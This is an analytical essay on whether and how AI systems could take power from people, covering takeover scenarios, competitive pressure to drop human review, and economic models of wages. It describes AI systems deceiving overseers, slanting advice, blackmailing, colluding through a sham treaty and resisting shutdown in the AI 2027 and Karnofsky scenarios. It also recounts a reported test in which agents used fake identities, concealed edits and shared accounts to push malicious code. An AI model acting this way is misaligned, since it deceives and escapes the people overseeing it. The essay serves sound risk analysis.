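Whether people lose power when AI systems gain it depends on the kind of power. "Power-to" is the capacity to do many different things, while "power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, but power-to can benefit everyone. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer and becomes rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. The instrumental argument, which holds that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, supports only the claim that they will seek power-to, so it doesn't follow that people will lose power.

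Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them if they consent and it serves their interests.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

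People could be disempowered without being incapacitated. If they kept most of the Earth's resources while AI systems took the rest of the galaxy, they might live well but have no say in most of what happened. That would be relative disempowerment, while incapacitation is close to absolute disempowerment.

AI systems that become able to do more might use that ability to gain power over people, either to direct their work or to stop them from switching the systems off. They might instead ignore people and use up what people need. A new mining technique can leave more metal for everyone, but an AI system that buys the farmland around a city leaves less of it for others.

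### Ten premises

Bales lists ten claims on which the case for human disempowerment relies. They needn't all be true for people to lose power, and people might keep power even if they were. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Premise | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems will pursue goals | Well supported, since companies build agents to do this |
| Some of their goals will be broad, covering long periods and large scales | Open, since most agents' tasks are still short |
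| People will lack the control needed to make these goals safe for humans | Plausible, since developers can't reliably predict what goals training produces |
| The goals will encourage power-seeking | Partly supported, since agents have seized access that helped with a task but haven't clearly sought lasting power |
| Some of these systems will be far more capable than people at relevant tasks | True of some tasks, though the best agent still fails most projects on the Remote Labor Index |
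| They will outnumber people | Likely if computing capacity keeps growing |
| People will voluntarily hand them substantial power | Likely wherever it pays |
| At some stage they will be able to control people but still need their work or fear their resistance | Uncertain |
| Force will serve them better than peaceful cooperation | Doubtful, and unnecessary for a peaceful takeover |
| They will gain power in ways that cost people theirs | Depends on whether they compete with people for scarce things, such as land, energy and political influence |

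Whether an AI system would have reason to take control depends largely on how broad its goals are. A system with one minute to advise on a single share trade has no reason to reshape civilisation, but one with the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals. Many systems with modest goals could also collectively strip people of resources, but Bales leaves that possibility for another paper.

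Bales calls the stage in the eighth premise the "Goldilocks zone". Weaker AI systems couldn't control people, and much stronger ones would gain little from doing so, because they could do the work better themselves and people would pose no threat to them. If AI improves steadily, it should pass through this zone, though perhaps only briefly. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to need them. The zone also doesn't matter if AI systems use up resources instead of controlling people, since a system that takes farmland for solar panels, for example, may have no use for the farmers.

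The ninth premise matters because a system that attacks people risks retaliation, including from AI systems that people still control. War harms even the winner, so trade may be a better way to get human labour. Bales thinks this weakens the argument for disempowerment, because its defenders then have to explain how economic ties would take power away from people. Economic ties sometimes do this. For example, critics have accused the Bretton Woods institutions (the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund) and China's Belt and Road programme of using economic ties to control other countries.

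Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong assumptions about AI, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to overpower them. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training the first system able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Then

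10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The hardware needed to train an AI system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well most of the time while companies install more of them. Meanwhile, some would recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once AI systems are in charge. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Alternatively, the copies might take over a company's servers and fake the results the company expects to see.

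Karnofsky treats these nonviolent steps as preparation for violence. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. In his scenario, AI systems use their secure property to develop weapons, build military robots and break into other people's equipment. His argument is therefore stronger support for the idea that AI systems could carry out the early stages of a takeover peacefully than that they could complete it peacefully.

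It also assumes that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. Some people expect a balance of power, since many companies and governments will have AI. Karnofsky replies that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. That is true only if the AI systems are all on the same side. If rival companies own the 300 million copies and use many of them to watch the rest, the total is a poor guide to who would win. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. Investigators could read the emails, or pose as an AI system and write to the conspirators. So far, the evidence of large-scale coordination comes from agents made by one company and working on similar tasks.

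To take control peacefully, AI systems would need to influence the people who make decisions. Outnumbering people would not be enough by itself. A company's staff usually far outnumber its directors but still take instructions from them.

### Advice, favours and dependence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how AI systems might take control without force. In one of its two endings, "race", a fictional American company called OpenBrain continues its research despite signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

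By December 2027 Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It works through existing institutions instead. It makes sure the committee overseeing it sees encouraging evidence and nothing alarming. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours a day because its advice is better than anyone else's. It slants that advice slightly, playing down arguments against its own interests, and brokers favours between politicians. It commits crimes, such as blackmailing a stubborn official, only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it.

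In the scenario, the AI system's users soon can hardly work without it. In 2028 it also manages the economy so well that people who lose their jobs are happy to be replaced. Critics lose credibility because the disasters they predicted never came. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that their story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It doesn't depend on an AI system that could talk anyone into anything, which many readers doubt is possible. Lobbyists often lose, partly because other lobbyists oppose them, but Agent-5 has the advantage of advising nearly everyone. A senator who doubts its advice might ask the Pentagon for a second opinion and get the same answer from another copy.

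Officials who took advice from AI systems built by rival makers might be harder to mislead, because one system could point out where another had slanted the facts. This protection would be weaker if the systems shared an interest in gaining more autonomy.

People can come to depend on an AI system without being deceived. Suppose a pensions ministry has closed its payments office because an AI system does the work, and would need six months to reopen it. If officials begin to suspect the system, they must weigh that suspicion against six months of missed pensions. They can still legally switch it off, but they would need much stronger evidence than before the office closed. The ministry could keep a shutdown practical by maintaining a backup, though it would have to pay for staff it seldom used.

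### Deceiving strangers: the UK test

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), researchers asked seven models to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. They gave the agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. Maintainers had to approve any change, so the agent researched them, created several fake identities and used these to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

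The agent also sent people files and messages to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

AISI counted 19 such actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

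Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But other agents broke out of the task's limits even though they had the instructions they needed.

The agents may also have thought that the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the test in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. A mistaken belief that the people weren't real is therefore a poor excuse for the behaviour, and may not explain it.

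The test is good evidence that an AI agent can resort to deceiving strangers in pursuit of an unrelated goal, but weaker evidence that the deception would work. The agent had days at most, its targets had no reason to trust it, and they were used to checking code from people they didn't know. Agent-5's targets have relied on it for months and have largely stopped checking. The agent in the test also tried to influence the maintainer only to get its code accepted. A test closer to the scenario would measure whether AI advisers that people already trust slant their advice to gain more autonomy, and whether those people notice.

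### Deals between AI systems

In *AI 2027*, China's rival AI system, DeepCent-2, is the first to understand what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two want different things, but they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 warns the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese systems give Beijing the same warning about America. Both governments give their systems more control over weapons and set up special economic zones, where AI systems direct the building of robot factories.

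In 2029 the systems propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The successor is supposed to help both nations flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals. This is a version of the merger that Dai described in 2008.

In the scenario, the two sides guard against cheating during the handover by replacing their old systems in stages and inspecting each other's progress. If one side backs out when 30% of its computers run Consensus-1, it has to fight that 30% as well as its opponent. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that governments could use the same method for an honest treaty, if they knew how to give an AI system the treaty's goals. The sham treaty in the scenario works because only the AI systems can check which goals Consensus-1 has.

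People then live in luxury while their leaders only appear to lead. Everyone knows the AI systems could overpower them, but nothing bad happens. Some philosophers would already call this domination, because on their view having power over people is enough, even if it is never used. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost all humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

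By the time the story turns to force, people have been unable to resist for some time. Consensus-1 kills them because its goals are so broad that it wants the land they live on, not because it needs to gain control. If its ambitions had stopped in 2029, the scenario would describe an almost bloodless disempowerment, though force would still have played a part, because the arms race supplied many of the factories and weapons that made resistance hopeless.

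*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up published in early 2026, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors. One of them builds Elara-3, which is loyal to its makers. Agent-4 escapes, gains influence over a dozen governments by offering to help them stand up to the United States, and allies itself with Deep-2, a Chinese system. The allies estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they bargain with Elara-3. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, but the other two tell their governments only about the arms-control treaty that comes with it.

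Under the deal, humans keep the Earth and a quarter of space, much as in Bales's example of a galaxy run mostly by AI systems. But threats of force shape the deal from the start. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have biological weapons and control many countries' missiles, and they bargain only after an Iranian drone attack on a data centre fails to start a wider war.

The two scenarios show which assumptions lead to different outcomes, though neither is evidence that these events are likely. In the first, every AI system involved in the deal works against people. In the second, one system works for people, and its makers get a share and find out what the other systems agreed. A loyal system makes a secret deal harder if it is strong enough that the others need its consent.

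### Would property rights keep the peace?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems a lawful alternative to conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals face a prisoner's dilemma by default. A system that owns nothing, and that people may switch off at any time, has little to lose by attacking, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike first.

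The following payoffs are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is what the AI system gets, and the second is what people get:

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI system keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI system attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1. Colluding agents can avoid this outcome by threatening to punish betrayal in later rounds. That threat fails here if the first attack succeeds, because the loser can no longer punish anyone.

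Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They argue that protecting AI systems from needless harm, as the law protects some animals, would do little for human safety, whereas economic rights would let humans and AI systems profit from many small exchanges that a war would end.

Suppose trade adds 3 points to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, so that each gets 6. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so neither side gains by starting a conflict. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If the other side keeps the peace with probability *p*, keeping the peace is worth 6*p* on average and attacking is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Peace is the better choice when *p* is above 50%. If trade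 adds 5 points instead of 3, the threshold falls to 25%.

This works only while AI systems gain enough from trading with people. If trade adds only 1 point to the AI system's payoff, the system gets 4 from peace and 5 from attacking, and the dilemma returns. Even a system that is better than people at everything might buy their labour, because its own time and hardware are limited. But the land and energy that people use might be worth more to it than their labour. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each partner becomes easier to replace. An AI system that could buy most of what it needs from other AI systems would lose little by fighting people.

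The proposal also assumes that AI systems want what property can buy. An agent that cares only about its grader's approval might have no use for savings, though one with a long project would have a use for them.

Another objection to giving AI systems property rights is that these rights would help them accumulate resources. AI systems would no longer need people to hold assets for them, and courts would protect their savings from confiscation. Suppose AI systems own 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest their profits, so that their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 3%. They would own more than people after about 30 years. Every exchange could be voluntary and leave both parties better off. Property rights could therefore speed up a peaceful loss of human control, even if they prevented a war.

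Salib and Goldstein are mainly trying to prevent violent catastrophe, and some loss of human influence might be acceptable if it achieves that. Lawmakers could also try to avoid that loss by letting AI systems trade while limiting how much they may own, or by barring them from buying land or funding politicians. But each limit makes peace less valuable to the AI systems. In the example, they must gain more than 2 points from trade to do better under peace than by attacking a peaceful partner, so a limit that cuts their gain from 3 points to less than 2 would bring back the original dilemma.

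## How competition hands decisions to AI systems

In the competitive version of the argument, companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because they would lose ground to rivals if they held back. This could happen even if no AI system wanted power, so the deals and property rights that might satisfy an ambitious system would not help.

### Getting what can be measured

Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was right. AI systems can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects measurable goals to pull further ahead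 of the goals they stand in for:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether someone is persuaded | Whether they have learned what is true |
| Reported crimes | Actual crimes |
| How satisfied people say they are | How good their lives are |
| Wealth on paper | Control over resources |

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80% of them. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall from 800 to 720. If they instead make the reporting form so tedious that only half of victims finish it, reports fall to 500, but there are still 1,000 burglaries. An AI system whose only target is fewer reports would choose the tedious form.

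People would probably notice this trick and change the target. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out what has gone wrong and leave that job to AI systems, which also learn from measurable results. Eventually, companies make much of their profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors who want their money to change the world have advisers who merely convince them that it has. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

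Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, doubted that things would get that far. A system that learns by trial and error has to get caught many times before it finds a trick that nobody notices, and each scandal makes people slower to trust the next system. This is a good reason to expect early warnings from simple systems, but it is less reassuring about systems that can work out in advance what an inspector will look for, as the OpenAI agents on the message board tried to do with a scorer they had only read about.

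The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence, so it belongs to the other version of the argument. He thinks this scenario could follow the first, because a society already run on measurable targets would give such systems many opportunities to gain influence. He considers neither scenario the most likely future, and wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would align AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe.

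### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a similar scenario among companies. Software firms sell a management assistant that studies a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistant can run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin trading mainly with one another, because they close deals faster than companies that wait for people. Robots and software replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

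Critch calls this network the "production web". It can run without any input from companies outside it. Its goods are cheap and plentiful, so competition authorities, which look for harm to consumers, have no case to bring. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are a threat, they depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. The web eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

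Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software automates engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of the business and boom, so the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

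If competition works like this, fixing or closing one AI company would achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, as well as making individual AI systems safer.

The story explains why companies automate, but it is less clear about why their owners lose out. An automated company can invest as aggressively as its rivals and still pay its profits to shareholders when they ask. For the owners to lose control, the company's systems must be pursuing something other than the owners' interests. Critch includes this in the story by making the companies' real objectives opaque products of training, which "maximising production" only loosely describes. No AI system in the story plots to seize power, but the outcome still depends on a modest failure of alignment,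 which competition then stops anyone from correcting.

The fatal ending is harder to believe, because shortages of food and water would give governments a reason to act long before most people died. Critch answers that acting might by then mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. They make six claims:

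1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If they come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
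4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

The second claim supports most of the others. A mining company that runs a remote town might pay for a clinic, partly because the union demands one and partly because the company needs healthy miners who are willing to live there. If machines take over the digging, the clinic could close without anyone turning against the miners. The company would no longer need them, and the union would lose its leverage because a strike would no longer cost the company anything.

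Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the influence they get from being needed, because they have never seen a society without it. Past regimes have seized property and committed genocide, but all of them needed people to work, obey and fight. This gave their subjects some influence, which eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. People might not have this influence in a society that ran on AI labour. Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to wages and ownership, to states that could fund themselves with taxes from AI companies, and to culture, which AI systems increasingly produce. They expect losses of influence in one area to speed up losses in the others.

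Retired people are a partial counterexample. Many governments pay them generously even though they do little paid work. But retired people vote, many have children who work, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them too. Their example shows that people can keep their influence after they stop working in a society that still needs most of its adults to work, but it doesn't show whether a whole population could.

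### Why a company would drop human review

The argument also needs a reason for companies to hand over decisions that they would rather keep. Suppose two rival insurers use AI systems to settle claims, and each can either have its staff review the decisions or let the system decide alone. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with Firm A's first:

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
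|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| Firm A drops review | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

Each insurer earns more by dropping staff review, whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 8 instead of the 10 they would earn if both kept it. Customers get most of the savings through lower prices, and each insurer pays for mistakes that its staff would have caught.

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that makes it hard for AI agents to collude, but here it works against people, and the remedies are similar. A $4 million fine for dropping review would make keeping it the better choice in both columns. Two insurers that expect to compete for years might also keep review if each threatens to drop it when the other does. With these profits, the threat works if each insurer values next year's profit at least 60% as much as this year's.

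Both remedies depend on someone noticing when a company drops review. A company can do this without announcing it, and its staff may stay at their desks and approve everything. If the insurers are in different countries, each government also has a reason not to fine its own insurers, as in Critch's story about the countries with loose rules.

But human review doesn't always cost a company more than it saves. It pays for itself when

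*e* × *k* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the share of decisions that the AI system gets wrong, *k* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, *L* is what an error costs the company and *c* is the cost of one review. Suppose an error costs $1,000, reviewers catch half of them and a review costs $10. If the system gets 4% of decisions wrong, a review saves $20 on average and is worth keeping. If the error rate falls to 1%, it saves $5 and the company has a reason to stop. Better AI can thus end human review without any change in what managers want.

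Reviewers who have grown used to agreeing with the system catch fewer errors, which lowers *k* and has the same effect. At the original 4% error rate, reviewers who catch only one error in ten save $4 per review. Liability has the opposite effect because it raises *L*. The formula leaves out harm to anyone the company doesn't have to compensate. A gradual loss of public influence is that kind of harm, since no court would make an insurer pay for its share of it.

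Kulveit and colleagues describe further pressures to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while training a human expert takes years. Employers pay taxes on wages and follow workplace safety rules, but few comparable costs apply to AI systems. Companies and students who expect AI to take over a skill also invest less in training for it, so fewer people can do the job even when a company might prefer a person.

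### How quickly delegation could spread

Suppose companies that delegate decisions to AI systems start with 1% of a market and grow faster than the rest. For every dollar they sell, other companies sell 99, so they reach half the market once they have grown 99 times as much as the others. If *g* is the difference between the two continuous annual growth rates, that takes

*t* = ln(99) / *g* years

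| Growth advantage per year | Years to half the market | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 679 |
| 5 percentage points | 92 | 136 |
| 20 percentage points | 23 | 34 |
| 50 percentage points | 9 | 14 |

With an advantage of 5 points, several generations of managers and lawmakers could watch the change and respond. If the advantage were 50 points, companies that delegate decisions to AI would have only 11% of the market after five years, and many people might consider them a niche, but their share would pass half of the market about four years later.

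The calculation assumes that no company changes its approach. Real companies would copy a successful rival, which would speed up the shift to AI decision-making, while customers who insist on dealing with a person would slow it down. The pace depends most on how much human control slows a company's growth. If keeping people in charge of important decisions slows growth by only one percentage point a year, competition would take centuries to push them out, and a small tax or subsidy could cancel the difference. Those who expect a fast loss of control have to show that the effect on growth is large.

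### How far delegation has gone

The best figures come from AI companies, which study their own staff. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises results that OpenAI published in November 2026. They cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to AI agents and that the agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
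|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

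In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest how a manager might choose between people and AI systems when the budget covers only one. Researchers thought less of the agents' judgement. They complained of "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, though they said agents had helped produce key insights for its successor.

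People at OpenAI also keep the most important decisions. They set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to the company's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. In the first half of the year, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

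Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

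Supervision at this scale is itself largely automatic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same measurements, adds that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that a real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checking and sends people the 50 or so it ranks as most urgent, roughly one in 2,000. That may be a sensible use of people's time, but it makes their control depend on the second system's ranking. They would be unlikely to discover a kind of misconduct that it consistently ranked as minor.

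Delegating to AI also seems to bring the competitive advantage that the argument depends on. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks had reached 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. These findings did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

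Outside AI companies, the evidence is thinner. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes a study of more than 20 companies by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who found employees moving into supervisory roles. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. This is consistent with the prediction that companies will stop investing in human skills, since people who are never hired as junior staff can't become the experts who later check AI systems. But the companies may also be hiring less simply to save money, and Anthropic was interviewing its own customers.

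A move into supervision could mean that people have kept control or are losing it. Supervisors who investigate odd results and overrule the system have more influence than they had when they did the work themselves, but those who approve 500 decisions an hour have almost none. The MIT finding doesn't show which is more common, and EconoTimes treats the wider loss of influence as a possible future rather than something researchers have measured.

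### Would loyal advisers foresee the trap?

If AI systems do what their users want, people could ask them where competition is leading. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Christiano's post, thinks this would make a world halfway to losing control unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and undo most of the manipulation. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control. The same objection applies to the production web. AI advisers would warn national leaders and the companies themselves of the coming disaster. Only a few countries have most of the world's computing capacity, so their leaders might agree on limits, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another.

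Firm A's adviser can predict that if both insurers drop review, each will earn $8 million instead of $10 million. It may still recommend dropping review, because A would earn only $6 million if it alone kept it. The adviser can help only by arranging an agreement that both sides can check, or by persuading a government to impose one. AI systems might be very good at this, but they might be equally good at finding loopholes for their clients.

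The objection also assumes that developers can build advisers that are loyal in the relevant way. Developers can train a system to give good advice about next quarter's profits because they soon find out whether the advice was right. Advice about whether a country is losing control of its future may take decades to verify. Until then, developers can measure only whether it sounds convincing, which is the problem Christiano started with. Even a loyal adviser serves a particular person, and an executive who profits from automation may not want to hear how it affects everyone else.

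Companies have shown they can slow down when a danger is obvious. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its safeguards. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra models because of their hacking abilities. The following week, the processors allocated to Astra in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses when new controls arrive. The restrictions weren't a failure, since OpenAI had good reason to limit Astra in particular, but the result resembles Critch's picture, in which blocking one route leaves the overall pressure almost unchanged.

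Loyal advisers would probably prevent the human extinction Critch describes, because almost any leader would give up a lot to avoid it. They offer less protection against a loss of influence that leaves people rich, because nobody can name the date by which leaders must act, and some leaders gain from waiting. The time to act could also be short. Christiano conceded in his exchange with Shulman that, if AI progress was fast, the gradual loss of influence might last only about a year before AI systems were able to take over by force.

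### Is adoption too slow to matter?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to remain in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that a new ability in the laboratory changes little until organisations learn to use it, which happens slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to be directing and checking AI systems.

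Much of the evidence from ordinary companies supports this view. The MIT researchers found employees becoming supervisors, as it predicts. The companies that Anthropic interviewed often got the most value from AI when they reorganised roles and workplaces around it, which takes longer than buying a subscription. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes other MIT research, which finds that AI is improving broadly across workplace tasks rather than in sudden shocks, giving companies and workers time to prepare.

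AI companies have moved much faster. The share of work at Anthropic that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and agents' total running time at OpenAI grew elevenfold. These companies have expert staff, unusually strong incentives and few rules about who may write their code, so a hospital or a court would take longer. But they also decide how quickly AI improves, and a few highly automated companies could affect everyone else before most employers have finished reorganising.

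Slow adoption weakens the case for an imminent loss of control more than the case for a gradual one. If companies that delegate decisions to AI grow 5 percentage points a year faster than their competitors, they would still take most of the market, but it would take them about as long as electricity took to transform the economy, or longer. The extra decades help if people use them to change the rules, for example by making companies liable for what their AI systems do, but the delay alone doesn't make human review cheaper.

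The claim that people will stay in control is the more important half of the objection, and researchers could test it. They could plant errors among an AI system's decisions, record how many its supervisors catch, and repeat the test a year later. They could also follow companies that restore human review after a costly mistake and see whether they lose customers to rivals that never had it. If supervisors keep catching errors and careful companies keep their customers, the pressure from competition is weaker than either Critch or Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

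## What happens to human income and ownership

Most adults get their share of what the economy produces by working, and companies make what people want partly because workers have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending is about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI systems take over most work, people will need another source of income to keep their influence over what companies make. The obvious source is ownership of the machines, though that may not be enough.

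### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Automation pushes wages both up and down. Machines that do part of a job make the worker who does the rest more productive, which raises pay. But each newly automated task leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, and workers crowd into those, which lowers pay. Korinek and Suh (2024) model the balance between these effects in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can.

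Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks. People can do any of them, machines can do only the automated ones, and the economy needs them all. Let *f* be the automated share of tasks, *K* the amount of machinery, *L* the number of workers and *A* the level of technology. With the value they use in their simulations for how easily one task can replace another, output is

*Y* = *A* / (*f*² / *K* + (1 − *f*)² / *L*)

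This holds while workers are scarce. Once *f* reaches *K* / (*K* + *L*), so few tasks require people that some workers do the same tasks as machines. The formula then takes its simplest form:

*Y* = *A*(*K* + *L*)

A worker now adds as much to output as one unit of machinery and earns the same. The following figures come from these formulas, with ten units of machinery per worker and *A* set to 1:

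| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Output never falls. Wages more than quadruple, then lose almost all of that gain while a tenth of tasks still require people.

The table keeps the amount of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it and workers become scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on whether machinery accumulates quickly enough to make up for the tasks that workers lose. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

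| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year they take over 1% of the tasks that still require people | They rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
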